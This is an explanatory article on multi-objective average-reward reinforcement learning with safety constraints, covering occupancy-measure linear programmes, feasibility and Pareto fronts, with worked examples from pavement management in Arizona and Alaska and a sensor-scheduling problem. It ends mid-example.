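# Multi-Objective Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning under Multiple Safety Constraints

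## Several long-run goals and several limits: the problem defined

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program or machine that chooses actions, learns from the results of its choices. In the basic form, the agent receives a single number, the reward, after each action and learns to collect as much reward as it can. Multi-objective reinforcement learning deals with several rewards that conflict, such as one for speed and one for saving energy. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits on harmful side effects. Average-reward reinforcement learning deals with agents that run without end, and measures the long-run average of their rewards and harmful side effects per step. Multi-objective average-reward reinforcement learning under multiple safety constraints combines all three, so the agent has several goals and several limits, each measured by a long-run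 average.

Such problems are common in engineering. A data centre's cooling plant, for example, has no natural end point, and its operator usually cares about more than one thing. The mathematics goes back to operations research in the 1950s, and probability theorists have long studied decision problems with several long-run averages, which they call constrained Markov decision processes. Much recent machine-learning work covers only part of the problem: several goals without limits, one goal with one limit, or tasks that restart after a fixed number of steps.

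### The model and the full problem

A Markov decision process (MDP) has a set of states, a set of actions and a table of transition probabilities $P(s'|s,a)$, the chance of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions. A stationary policy depends only on the current state and never changes, though it may choose randomly between actions.

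With $K$ goals and $m$ limits, each state-action pair carries $K$ rewards $r_1,\dots,r_K$ and $m$ costs $c_1,\dots,c_m$. For any one of these functions, written $g$, the long-run average under $\pi$ is

$$J_g(\pi)=\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} g(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

When $g$ is a reward, this is the average reward, or gain. The full problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \big(J_{r_1}(\pi),\dots,J_{r_K}(\pi)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{c_j}(\pi)\le d_j,\quad j=1,\dots,m,$$

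where $d_j$ is the highest tolerable average of cost $j$. With a single reward this is a constrained MDP (CMDP). Sign conventions vary. Yu, Baek and Lee (2026), in *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs*, require an average to stay above a floor, while Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, minimise costs instead of maximising rewards. A change of sign turns one form into the other.

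In a finite MDP, the limit in the formula exists for every stationary policy, but it may not exist if the policy changes over time. For example, if an agent incurs a cost of 0 for 10 steps, 1 for the next 100, 0 for the next 1,000 and so on, the running average never settles. Authors then use the pessimistic value. For rewards, this is the lower end of the swing (the limit inferior), as in *Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Long-run Average Objectives* (Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues, 2011). For costs, it is the upper end (the limit superior), as in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025).

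In a small invented example, a computer server is either cool or hot. When it is cool, its operator can run it fast, which finishes 3 jobs per step and uses 4 units of electricity, or slowly, which finishes 1 job and uses 1 unit. A fast step makes the server hot with probability one half, and a slow step keeps it cool. A hot server can only run slowly. It finishes 1 job per step, uses 2 units because the fans are on, and cools down with probability one half. The two goals are to finish many jobs and to use little electricity. The limit is that the server may be hot at most a quarter of the time.

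### Feasible policies and best compromises

A policy is feasible if it meets every limit, and a problem is feasible if such a policy exists. A problem can be infeasible even when each limit can be met on its own. Suppose a workshop must run one of two machines at every step, one noisy and one dusty. If it runs the noisy machine a fraction $p$ of the time, average noise is $p$ and average dust is $1-p$. With limits of 0.4 on each, the workshop can meet either limit alone, but no policy meets both, because the two averages always add up to 1. With limits of 0.5, the workshop must divide its time equally. With limits of 0.6, any $p$ from 0.4 to 0.6 is feasible, and at $p=0.5$ both averages are 0.1 below their limits.

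The Slater condition requires this kind of slack. For some $\delta>0$, called the Slater constant, a single policy $\pi$ must satisfy $J_{c_j}(\pi)\le d_j-\delta$ for every $j$. The workshop satisfies the condition when its limits are 0.6 but not when they are 0.5, although the problem is still feasible at 0.5. The condition matters most when the agent has to learn the transition probabilities, because its estimates always contain some error and a policy with no slack leaves no margin for it. Aggarwal, Mondal and Bai (2024), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Average Reward Objective*, assume a Slater constant above a threshold that shrinks as the agent gathers experience. They write their problem with a single limit and remark that the results extend easily to several.

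One policy is seldom best for every goal. A policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every goal and strictly better on at least one. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy dominates it, and the Pareto front is the set of value vectors these policies achieve. Limits restrict the comparison to feasible policies, which are those that satisfy every limit. In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) call a feasible policy safe Pareto optimal if no other feasible policy dominates it, and the values of these policies form the safe Pareto front. They study episodic tasks, which restart after a fixed number of steps, but the same definition applies to long-run averages.

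Li and colleagues point out that computing the ordinary front and then deleting the policies that break a limit can lose good policies. Suppose there are only three policies and the cost limit is 0.5. Policy A scores 5 on both goals with a cost of 0.8, policy B scores 4 on both with a cost of 0.2, and policy C scores 6 and 1 with a cost of 0.1. A dominates B, so the ordinary front contains only A and C, and deleting A leaves only C. But B also belongs on the safe front, because it is feasible and C does not dominate it. Most people would probably choose B over C.

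### Averages and discounted sums

Most reinforcement learning maximises a discounted sum $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$ rather than an average. The discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1, so later rewards count for less and the total stays finite. Sometimes this is the right model. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) gives the examples of money that earns interest and a process that stops with probability $1-\gamma$ at every step. Where neither applies, $\gamma$ is an artificial choice, and discounting can lead to the wrong conclusion about whether a policy meets a limit.

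Consider a policy with a cost of 0 for 300 steps and 1 at every step after that. To compare discounted costs with averages, multiply them by $1-\gamma$, so that a constant cost of 1 has the value 1. At $\gamma=0.99$ the normalised discounted cost is

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=300}^{\infty}\gamma^t=\gamma^{300}=0.99^{300}\approx 0.049.$$

The policy satisfies a discounted-cost limit of 0.05, even though it eventually starts doing harm at every step and never stops, so its average cost is 1. If the discount factor is raised to 0.999, the policy's discounted cost rises to 0.74 and exceeds the limit, but a policy that waits 3,000 steps before doing harm still satisfies it.

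Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* that choosing a better discount factor does not solve the problem. The discounted value from the starting state gives too much weight to early rewards, and a long-running agent may never return to that state. If one instead averages the discounted values over the states the agent visits, weighted by how often it visits them, the result is the average reward divided by $1-\gamma$, so the discount factor no longer affects which policy is best.

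Another option is to push $\gamma$ towards 1. In a finite MDP with one reward and no limits, every $\gamma$ above some critical value has an optimal policy that also maximises the average. Naik and colleagues object that the critical value depends on how long actions take to have an effect, which the agent does not know beforehand, and that most algorithms for discounted values become unstable as $\gamma$ approaches 1. According to *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025), the approach succeeds mainly where the best action is much better than the alternatives.

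Limits on average cost also have a serious weakness, because they ignore costs incurred over any finite period. A policy with a cost of 1 for a million steps and 0 ever after has an average cost of 0, since the running average after those steps is $1{,}000{,}000/T$ at step $T$, which tends to zero. If each step lasts a minute, the policy does harm continuously for almost two years and still meets every average-cost limit, however strict. It would violate a discounted limit at $\gamma=0.99$, since nearly all of the discounted weight is on the first thousand steps.

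An expansion that Dewanto and Gallagher discuss shows where the lost harm goes. For $\gamma$ close to 1, the discounted value is roughly

$$\frac{\text{gain}}{1-\gamma}+\text{bias},$$

where the bias collects the temporary effects that the average leaves out. In this example the gain is 0 and the bias is 1,000,000. Gain is the least selective of a whole family of criteria, and stricter members of the family compare the bias as well. Most work on constrained problems keeps to the gain. Studies of learning agents deal with early harm separately, by adding up how far the agent exceeds its limits while it learns.

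### The occupancy measure

All the averages of a policy follow from one table, the occupancy measure. It records the long-run fraction of time that the agent spends in each state-action pair:

$$\mu_\pi(s,a)=\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Pr{}_\pi(s_t=s,\ a_t=a).$$

The reward or cost at time $t$ is the sum, over all pairs, of $g(s,a)$ times an indicator that equals 1 if the agent is at that pair and 0 otherwise. Taking the expectation turns each indicator into a probability, and averaging over time turns each probability into an entry of the table. Hence

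$$J_g(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,g(s,a).$$

Every one of the $K+m$ averages is therefore linear in $\mu_\pi$. For the server, the tables of four stationary policies look like this:

| | Always fast when cool | Always slow | Fast with probability 1/2 | Fast with probability 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cool and fast | 0.50 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Cool and slow | 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Hot and slow | 0.50 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
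| Jobs per step | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.67 | 1.50 |
| Electricity per step | 3.00 | 1.00 | 2.33 | 2.00 |
| Share of time hot | 0.50 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

The averages are linear in the time fractions but not in the policy's probabilities. To get results halfway between those of the two pure policies, the server must choose fast with probability one third, not one half, because a server that runs fast soon gets hot and then has no choice to make. One third is also the highest probability that meets the limit. Any probability from zero to one third is safe Pareto optimal here, since completing more jobs always uses more electricity.

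Which tables are possible? The entries must be non-negative and add up to 1, and the agent must enter each state as often as it leaves it:

$$\sum_a \mu(s',a)=\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,P(s'|s,a)\quad\text{for every } s'.$$

These conditions and the limits are also linear, so with one goal the problem becomes a linear programme, which standard software can solve. The policy recovered from the table chooses action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\mu(s,a)/\sum_{a'}\mu(s,a')$. Assuming the MDP is unichain, Luo and Pappas prove that every table that satisfies the conditions belongs to some stationary policy.

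### How the states hang together

That assumption is one of several about whether an agent can end up confined to part of the system. A recurrent class is a set of states that the agent never leaves once it is inside, and in which it keeps returning to every state. A transient state is one that the agent eventually stops visiting. Authors sort MDPs by the recurrent classes that policies produce:

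- In an ergodic MDP the agent keeps returning to every state under every stationary policy. Picture a circular bus line whose driver chooses the speed but cannot skip a stop. Some authors, Aggarwal and colleagues among them, also rule out visits in a fixed rhythm.
- In a unichain MDP every stationary policy produces exactly one recurrent class, possibly with some transient states. Picture a river basin in which every stream reaches the same lake. The server is an example, because a policy of always running slowly leaves the hot state behind for good.
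- In a weakly communicating MDP some policy leads from any state to any other, apart from states that are transient under every policy. Picture two islands with a ferry that the agent may take or refuse.
- A multichain MDP can have separate recurrent classes with no way back between them. Picture two valleys behind one-way gates.

Each class contains the one before it if "multichain" means any MDP, as it does in *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs* (2026). Dewanto and Gallagher also give a narrower definition, under which an MDP is multichain if at least one policy produces two recurrent classes. The islands are multichain in this sense, since an agent that always refuses the ferry stays on the island where it started. *Deterministic MDPs with Adversarial Rewards and Bandit Feedback* (2012) points out that the communicating classes are more general because their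 conditions must hold only for some policy, while those of the stricter classes must hold for every policy.

The class of an MDP determines how much the starting state affects long-run averages. In a unichain MDP, each stationary policy has the same average from every starting state. In a weakly communicating MDP, a policy's average may depend on the starting state, but the best achievable average of a single reward is the same everywhere. In the general case, even the best average may depend on the starting state, as *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) explains. Yu and colleagues note that outside the unichain case, stationary policies may fail to produce some of the tables that satisfy the linear programme's balance conditions.

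### Three meanings of "the limit is met"

The formula for $J$ contains an expectation, so a limit on $J_{c_j}$ holds on average over all possible runs. This is the usual meaning in the literature, but it can hide large differences between runs. Brázdil and colleagues describe a file server that gives a user a connection of 2,000 kB per second with probability 20% and one of 20 kB per second otherwise. The expected speed is 416 kB per second, which no user gets. They contrast this with requiring that the long-run average of an individual run reach a given level with at least a stated probability. When that probability is 1, the limit holds in almost every run.

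Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, examine an example by Haviv in which the two meanings conflict. With probability one half, the system enters a region where it spends 0.2 of its time in bad states, whatever the agent does. Otherwise, the agent chooses between a region that pays 10 dollars a step and one that pays 20 dollars a step but spends 0.1 of the time in bad states. The expected share of time in bad states must not exceed 0.125. Choosing the 20-dollar region would bring it to $0.5\times0.2+0.5\times0.1=0.15$, so the agent has to choose the 10-dollar region. It therefore earns half as much because of bad states in a region it did not enter. If the limit instead has to hold in almost every run, no policy is feasible, since half of all runs spend 0.2 of their time in bad states.

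A limit in expectation can also be too loose. In another example from Chong and colleagues, a person holds a lottery ticket and may be broke for at most 0.3 of the time in expectation. If the chance of winning is below one in eleven, the best feasible policy is to squander the prize, because a win is so rare that what follows it barely changes the expected time spent broke. Chong and colleagues propose placing limits only on what a decision can still influence, which restores the richer region in Haviv's example.

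Both examples depend on separate regions. If a stationary policy has a single recurrent class, the average of almost every run equals the expected average, a standard fact that *Multidimensional beyond worst-case and almost-sure problems for mean-payoff objectives* (2015) recalls. So in a unichain MDP, a stationary policy that meets its limits in expectation also meets them in almost every run.

The strictest kind of constraint requires the cost to stay within its bound at every moment. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats this as a separate type of problem, with applications such as planetary exploration and healthcare. A limit on an average is never equivalent, because even a limit of zero on the average time spent in unsafe states allows the million bad steps described earlier.

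A change to the model can close this gap. Every unsafe state becomes a trap that the agent cannot leave, and the agent receives a reward of 1 for each step in a safe state and 0 in a trap. A run that stays safe for ever has an average reward of 1 and any other run has an average of 0, so the expected average equals the probability of staying safe for ever. *Probabilistic Safety Guarantee for Stochastic Control Systems Using Average Reward MDPs* (2025) uses linear programmes for average-reward MDPs to compute the probability of staying safe. In *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (2026), an average of 1 identifies the states from which the agent can stay safe with certainty. The drawback is that the modified model is usually multichain.

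### Limits and penalties

An engineer could also replace the limits with a penalty on the reward, maximising $J_r(\pi)-\lambda J_c(\pi)$ for some weight $\lambda$. The main argument for a limit is that people usually know what threshold they want but rarely know what $\lambda$ should be. The server's owner can say how much overheating the hardware tolerates, but would struggle to say how many jobs an hour of overheating is worth. Li and colleagues add that treating safety as another goal does not guarantee it, because the outcome depends on the weights.

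A suitable weight often gives the same answer. This weight, called the multiplier, penalizes breaking the limit. Yu and colleagues prove that in any feasible weakly communicating MDP with one reward and one limit, some multiplier gives the same optimal value as the constrained problem, a property known as strong duality.

In the server example, if jobs are the only goal, running fast whenever possible scores $2-0.5\lambda$ and running slowly scores 1, where $\lambda$ is the penalty on hot time. When $\lambda$ is below 2, the fast policy scores higher but breaks the limit. When $\lambda$ is above 2, the slow policy scores higher but completes only 1 job per step, although the limit would allow 1.5. At $\lambda=2$, all four policies in the table tie. Adding back the penalty on the permitted quarter of hot time then gives the correct optimal value, $1+2\times0.25=1.5$, but doesn't identify the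 policy that achieves it. An algorithm that adjusts $\lambda$ by trial and error can end up switching between the fast and slow policies. Agnihotri lists unstable oscillation and weak satisfaction of the limits among the common failings of penalty and multiplier methods.

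## Arizona's highways: least cost subject to road standards

In fiscal year 1980–81 the Arizona Department of Transportation began choosing its road repairs with a constrained MDP. *A Statewide Pavement Management System* (Golabi, Kulkarni and Way, 1982) describes the model, which produced maintenance policies for each mile of the state's 7,400-mile highway network. The system minimized cost subject to standards for road condition. Because it had only one objective, it covers only part of the full problem, but it is an early and large example of limits on long-run averages in daily use.

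The model treats pavement wear as a Markov process. Traffic and weather move a stretch of road from one condition to a worse one with certain probabilities, and repairs move it back. According to *20/30 Hindsight*, a 1996 account of the system, a linear programme finds the cheapest way to keep the network at specified standards. The department solved this programme for all the state's pavements together.

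Golabi and colleagues, who built the system, estimate that it saved 14 million dollars in its first year, almost a third of the state's budget for preserving roads. They forecast savings of another 101 million over the next four years.

Alaska later hired the same firm, Woodward-Clyde Consultants, to build a similar system, and its records give more detail on where such savings come from. Johnson, Connor and Kulkarni, in *Organizational Implementation and Application of Alaska's Pavement Management System*, compared the model's recommendations with ten years of actual spending on the two largest groups of roads, and extended the comparison to the other groups. They projected savings of 3.9 million dollars a year, about 12 percent of the budget, and thought most of this came from better timing. The department used to resurface the whole of an earlier project at once, because crews had built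 it all at the same time, even if only some of its miles needed the work. Inspecting each mile would probably have produced some of that gain even without a linear programme.

### Shares of a network

Alaska's engineers divided their roads into one-mile segments and sorted them into more than 70 categories by traffic, climate, type of ground and similar features. Within a category, each state of the MDP is a combination of measurements, such as a roughness of 65 inches per mile and 5 percent fatigue cracking. For each repair action, a table gives the probability that a segment moves from its current state to each of the others.

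The unknowns in the programme are the proportions of miles in each category that should be in each state and receive each action in a given year. They form an occupancy measure, but each entry is now a fraction of miles rather than the fraction of time that one road spends in a state-action pair. The two fractions agree in the long run when many miles wear independently with the same probabilities.

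Working with proportions also keeps the problem small. Medury and Madanat (2013), in *Incorporating Network Considerations into Pavement Management Systems*, calculate that ten roads, each in one of eight possible conditions, have $8^{10}$ joint conditions, more than a billion. The programme over proportions needs only one variable for each state-action pair, however many miles of road there are.

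A standard is then a limit on a proportion of road sections. Zaghloul, Helali and Bekheet (2006), in *Development and Implementation of Arizona Department of Transportation (ADOT) Pavement Management System*, report examples of such proportions from the software that later replaced Arizona's system: the share of interstate sections with a serviceability rating below 3.5, the share of other highway sections with a rating below 3.2, and the share of each group with 15 percent cracking or more. A ceiling on any of these shares is one such limit.

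In Alaska, committees of senior officials chose the targets, starting from the average condition of each category at the time. The model calculated what each target would cost, so choosing the targets also committed the department to a budget. The committees could instead have fixed the budget and used the same programme to find the best road condition it would pay for, making cost the limit and condition the goal.

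### The linear programme step by step

The unknowns are the entries $\mu(s,a)$ of the occupancy measure. Let $c_0$ be the money spent, and let $c_1,\dots,c_m$ be the costs with limits $d_1,\dots,d_m$.

The balance equations hold because a road must enter a state again before it can leave it again. Over $T$ periods, the numbers of entries and exits therefore differ by at most one, and this difference divided by $T$ goes to zero as $T$ grows. In the long run, exits from state $s'$ make up a fraction $\sum_a\mu(s',a)$ of all periods and entries make up a fraction $\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)P(s'|s,a)$, so the two fractions must be equal. There is one such equation for each state, but one is redundant because every exit from one state is an entry to some state.

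Doubling every $\mu(s,a)$ would leave the balance equations true, so the programme also needs a normalisation: the fractions must add up to 1. Each limit then adds one row, and the whole programme is

$$\begin{aligned}
\min_{\mu\ge 0}\quad & \sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,c_0(s,a)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_a\mu(s',a)=\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,P(s'|s,a)\quad\text{for every } s',\\
& \sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)=1,\\
& \sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,c_j(s,a)\le d_j,\quad j=1,\dots,m.
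\end{aligned}$$

The policy recovered from a solution is $\pi(a|s)=\mu(s,a)/x(s)$, where $x(s)=\sum_a\mu(s,a)$ is the total time in state $s$. If $x(s)=0$, any action will do. Substituting $\mu(s,a)=x(s)\pi(a|s)$ into the balance equations gives

$$x(s')=\sum_s x(s)\sum_a\pi(a|s)\,P(s'|s,a).$$

So if the road is in each state $s$ with probability $x(s)$ in one period, the same is true in the next. In a unichain MDP, each stationary policy has only one distribution that stays unchanged in this way, and the long-run fractions of time spent in each state match it from any starting state. The policy therefore achieves exactly the averages in the solution. In other MDPs, a policy can have several such distributions, and the agent may settle into the wrong one.

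*Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (Singh, Gupta and Shroff, 2020) states this programme for a reward and any number of limits. In the unichain case, the recovered policy is optimal even among policies that use the entire history, because the counting argument applies to every way of choosing actions.

Alan Manne and Guy de Ghellinck independently published linear programmes for average-reward decision problems in 1960. In *Steady-State Planning in Expected Reward Multichain MDPs* (2020), Atia, Beckus and colleagues trace the constrained theory through books by Derman (1970), Kallenberg (1983), Puterman (1994) and Altman (1999). They credit Kallenberg with the foundations for multichain models, though optimal policies for these models were intractable to compute with his approach.

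### A road with two conditions

A small invented example can be solved by hand. A road is either good or worn. A good road becomes worn with probability 0.2 per period. A worn road stays worn until a crew repairs it. A repair costs 10 and makes the road good by the next period. The road may be worn at most 30% of the time, and because repairs delay traffic, they may occur in at most 15% of periods.

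Let $w$ be the fraction of time that the road is worn and $q$ the fraction of periods with a repair. The road is good for $1-w$ of the time. It is good in a given period either because it was good before and did not wear out, or because a crew has just repaired it, so the balance equation is

$$1-w=0.8(1-w)+q,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad q=0.2(1-w).$$

The average cost is $10q=2(1-w)$. The table's remaining entry, time spent worn without repair, is $w-q=1.2w-0.2$. This cannot be negative, so $w$ is at least $1/6$.

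The limit on worn time requires $w\le 0.30$. The limit on repairs requires $0.2(1-w)\le 0.15$, which means $w\ge 0.25$. The feasible values are therefore exactly those from 0.25 to 0.30. To find the probability of repairing a worn road, divide $q$ by $w$:

| Rule for a worn road | Share of time worn | Share of periods with a repair | Cost per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always repair | 0.167 | 0.167 | 1.67 |
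| Repair with probability 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 1.50 |
| Repair with probability 0.467 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 1.40 |
| Never repair | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The only deterministic stationary policies are to always repair a worn road or never repair it, and each breaks a limit. The cheapest feasible policy repairs a worn road with probability 0.467. An agency that wanted the best road within the limit on repairs would choose 0.6. If it cared about both cost and condition, every value of $w$ between 0.467 and 0.6 would be safe Pareto optimal.

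The example barely satisfies the Slater condition, because a policy can stay at most about 0.008 below both limits, at $w\approx0.292$. The result is therefore sensitive to the estimated rate of wear. If a good road actually wears out with probability 0.22, two percentage points above the estimate, keeping worn time at 0.30 takes repairs in $0.22\times0.70=0.154$ of periods, and the problem is no longer feasible.

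### Proving that limits contradict each other

Suppose the agency tightens the limit on repairs to 0.12 of periods. Never repairing meets this limit and always repairing meets the limit on worn time, but no policy meets both. The balance equation can be rewritten as

$$q+0.2w=0.2,$$

which holds for every policy. If both limits held, the left side would be at most $0.12+0.2\times0.30=0.18$, which is a contradiction.

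The agency can use the same equation to work out how much it must relax either limit. It can keep worn time at 0.30 if it allows repairs in at least 0.14 of periods, or keep repairs at 0.12 if it accepts a road that is worn 0.40 of the time.

Every infeasible set of limits in a finite unichain MDP has a proof of this kind. By Farkas' lemma, a standard theorem about linear inequalities, there are weights $y_1,\dots,y_m\ge 0$ such that

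$$\sum_j y_j J_{c_j}(\pi)>\sum_j y_j d_j\quad\text{for every policy }\pi.$$

The weights are 1 for repairs and 0.2 for worn time in the road example, and 1 and 1 for the workshop's noisy and dusty machines. Anyone can check a proof that the limits are incompatible by treating the weighted sum of the limited quantities as a single cost and solving an ordinary MDP without limits. If the lowest achievable average exceeds the weighted sum of the limits, no policy can meet them all. This is useful when different offices have set the limits, because the weights show which ones conflict.

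### What a standard costs

Under the original limits, the cheapest policy leaves the road worn as often as the limit allows. If the limit on worn time is $d$, the lowest cost is $2(1-d)$, so raising $d$ by 0.01 saves 0.02 per period, and the limit's multiplier is 2. The limit on repairs has a multiplier of 0 because the best policy repairs the road in 0.14 of periods and would not repair it more often if allowed.

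A repair costs 10 and keeps the road good for five periods on average, since the chance of wearing out is one in five each period. Avoiding one worn period therefore costs $10/5=2$, which explains the price of 2. As in the server example, all policies tie at this price, so it does not determine which policy is right.

The price remains 2 as the agency tightens the limit on worn time from 0.30 to 0.25. Below 0.25, the agency can't meet the limit however much it spends, because that would take more repairs than it is allowed.

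A limit with a price of zero can still look important to engineers, as happened in Alaska. Shortly before it introduced its system, the state raised the weight limit for tandem truck axles from 34,000 to 38,000 pounds, which increased the load on its roads by about 28 percent. If all pavements had suffered fatigue that much sooner, the extra upkeep would have cost $12 million a year. Johnson and colleagues used the model to estimate the cost at $3.1 million. Many rural roads already had more resistance to fatigue than they needed and came up for repair because they were rough, and the heavier trucks increased roughness and rutting by only an estimated 7.5 percent. Fatigue on those roads was below its limit, so the increase added little to the cost of upkeep.

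### Why limits force a policy to randomise

A finite MDP without constraints always has a deterministic stationary policy that is optimal for average reward. Adding constraints can make randomisation necessary, and the linear programme gives a bound on how much is needed.

If a linear programme of this kind has a solution, it has one at a corner of the feasible region, where the number of positive entries is at most the number of independent equations that hold. With $n$ states, the balance equations and the normalisation give $n$ independent equations, since one balance equation is redundant. Each limit that holds with equality adds one more, so with $k$ such limits, at most $n+k$ entries are positive. Each state that the agent keeps visiting needs at least one positive entry for its action, which leaves at most $k$ extra entries. A state that the agent stops visiting uses up one equation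 and has no positive entries, so it does not change this count. Some optimal policy therefore randomises in at most $k$ states.

In the road example, only the limit on worn time holds with equality, and the policy randomises only when the road is worn. By the same counting argument, in a network with 70 categories of road and one shared budget, the budget constraint can require the policy to randomise in only one state of one category. Standards for each category can require it to randomise in other states.

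An agency with a single road might find it odd to decide on repairs at random, and it can avoid this by recording how long the road has been worn. Suppose it always repairs the road in its second worn period. A typical cycle then has five good periods and two worn ones, so the road is worn $2/7\approx0.286$ of the time and under repair in $1/7\approx0.143$ of periods. Both values are within the limits, and the cost is 1.43 per period, slightly above the optimum of 1.40. This rule is deterministic, but it depends on the road's history as well as its present condition.

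In a network, randomising means treating a fraction of the miles. Suppose there are 1,000 miles of the invented road and 300 of them are worn. The policy repairs 140 of the worn miles each year, or 46.7 percent. Someone has to choose which 140, but the choice doesn't have to be random. Each year 140 of the 700 good miles also wear out, so the totals stay the same.

The programme does not determine which miles to repair, because it treats miles in the same category and condition as interchangeable. Medury and Madanat point out that agencies have to choose them using engineering judgement or additional software. The choice matters when roads depend on each other. If four roads form a single route, closing any one of them cuts the route, but if they run side by side, traffic can use the others. A limit on the share of miles under repair does not distinguish between these cases. Medury and Madanat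 also list shared weather and traffic among the ways roads depend on each other. A hard winter could push the worn share well above 30 percent in one year even if the long-run average were right.

In earlier work, Medury and Madanat proposed one remedy, which gives each road its own yes-or-no variables for the current year and uses proportions only for later years. The agency solves the problem again each year. This method is optimal when the budget is the only link between roads. When there are limits that depend on which roads are closed, its plans are still feasible but not necessarily optimal. The formulation minimises discounted costs over a fixed planning period, so its guarantees do not carry over directly to long-run averages.

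### From the present roads to the long-run plan

Since no finite period affects a long-run average, a network that starts with half its miles worn can have more worn miles than its standard allows for years and still meet its limits. Alaska's system handled this with two models. The long-run model finds a steady state, in which the share of miles in each condition and the yearly budget stay constant. The short-run model starts from the network's current condition and finds a policy that reaches the steady state within a chosen number of years, such as five or ten.

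The short-run model replaces the single table $\mu$ with one table for each year. The balance equations now link successive years:

$$\sum_a\mu_{t+1}(s',a)=\sum_{s,a}\mu_t(s,a)\,P(s'|s,a).$$

The first table must match the current condition of the roads, and the last must match the long-run solution. Any limit can apply to each year separately, and the programme remains linear.

For the invented road, if $w_t$ is the share of miles worn in year $t$ and $q_t$ the share repaired, then

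$$w_{t+1}=0.2+0.8w_t-q_t.$$

Suppose half the miles are worn at the start. To cut the worn share to 0.30 by the next year, crews would have to repair 0.30 of the network, twice the permitted amount. If they repair the permitted 0.15 each year, the worn share falls to 0.45, then 0.41, then 0.378, and reaches 0.30 after eight years. Over those eight years, the fast plan costs about 7 percent more than the slow one (12.8 against 11.9 per mile) because miles repaired sooner also start wearing out again sooner. However, the slow plan leaves drivers with rougher roads in the meantime.

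Alaska's committees faced the same choice and chose a ten-year transition. A six-year transition would have cost about 20 percent more.

### Later revisions

Whether any such plan is optimal depends on the transition probabilities, and Arizona's needed correction. In *Probabilistic Behavior of Pavements*, Wang, Zaniewski and Way (1994) estimated new transition tables from the state's pavement records and checked what the one-step probabilities implied about wear over many years. They found that the Markov model with the revised tables matched actual pavement behaviour satisfactorily. By then a version of the system ran on microcomputers.

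For Nevada's transportation department, Sebaaly, Venukanthen and colleagues (2001) reviewed the consultants' work for Alaska, Arizona and Kansas in *Development of Pavement Network Optimization System*. They thought few people in the field could thoroughly understand the method, which would leave agencies dependent on consultants, and that it would be very difficult to explain to legislators. They were also unimpressed by some of the data, such as Alaska's, where the fitted relation between roughness and maintenance cost explained only a fifth of the variation in cost.

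The criticism of the data is hard to answer because the road example can tolerate so little error. Alaska's experience partly answers the criticism about complexity. Getting from the finished software to a first list of projects took three years of briefings, but about 90 percent of the federally funded projects on that list then went into the six-year plan.

Arizona eventually replaced its system. According to Zaghloul and colleagues, the old tools were adequate for their original purpose, but the department also wanted software for day-to-day maintenance and decisions about individual projects. The new program predicts the condition of each section of road and uses decision trees to select treatments. It can still minimise cost for a required level of performance or maximise effectiveness for a given budget.

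Linear programming remained in use elsewhere. *Data-driven pavement maintenance and rehabilitation strategies for GDOT's new state route prioritization*, a 2019 report for Georgia's transportation department, combines it with Markov transition tables. Arizona still plans around condition targets. Its June 2025 *Transportation Asset Management Plan* (Anderson, 2025) includes ten-year projections for interstate pavement under the traditional share of the budget and under a larger one, as well as projections for other highways with reduced investment.

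## A sensor with limited power: computing every best trade-off

An operator needs the whole Pareto front to see the best result for every budget, not just the two in Arizona's plan. Luo and Pappas show how to compute it exactly in average-cost problems, using the example of a sensor with limited energy that has to decide when to transmit. The example has two goals and no constraints, so it covers only part of the full problem, but the same geometry shows what happens when constraints are added.

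### When to transmit

The sensor observes a system that changes partly at random and tracks it with a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a changing quantity from noisy measurements. At each step, the sensor either sends its estimate to a distant receiver or sends nothing. A transmission arrives with probability $p_s$, and the sensor learns whether it arrived. After a delivery, the receiver's estimate is as good as the sensor's. Until the next delivery, the receiver extrapolates from that estimate, and its expected error grows.

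The state of this MDP is the number of steps since the last delivery, capped to keep the MDP finite. The two quantities to minimise are the receiver's average error, $J_1$, and the fraction of steps in which the sensor transmits, $J_2$.

If each transmission carries a fixed penalty $\lambda$, the best policy is a threshold policy. The sensor stays silent until the last delivery is a certain number of steps old, then transmits at every step until an estimate gets through. Luo and Pappas take this result from Leong, Dey and Quevedo (2015), in *Sensor Scheduling in Variance Based Event Triggered Estimation with Packet Drops*. The result assumes that the sensor sends a processed estimate. If the sensor instead sends raw measurements of a system with several variables, Leong and colleagues give counterexamples in which no threshold policy is optimal.

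Each corner of the front is optimal for some price, so each corner is a threshold policy. Computing the front then takes no optimisation, only the two averages for each threshold. If the sensor stays silent for $n$ steps after each delivery, it needs $1/p_s$ attempts on average to get the next estimate through. A full cycle lasts $n+1/p_s$ steps, so

$$J_2=\frac{1/p_s}{n+1/p_s}=\frac{1}{1+np_s}.$$

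In a small invented example, half of all transmissions arrive and the error equals the number of steps since the last delivery. The first four thresholds give these results:

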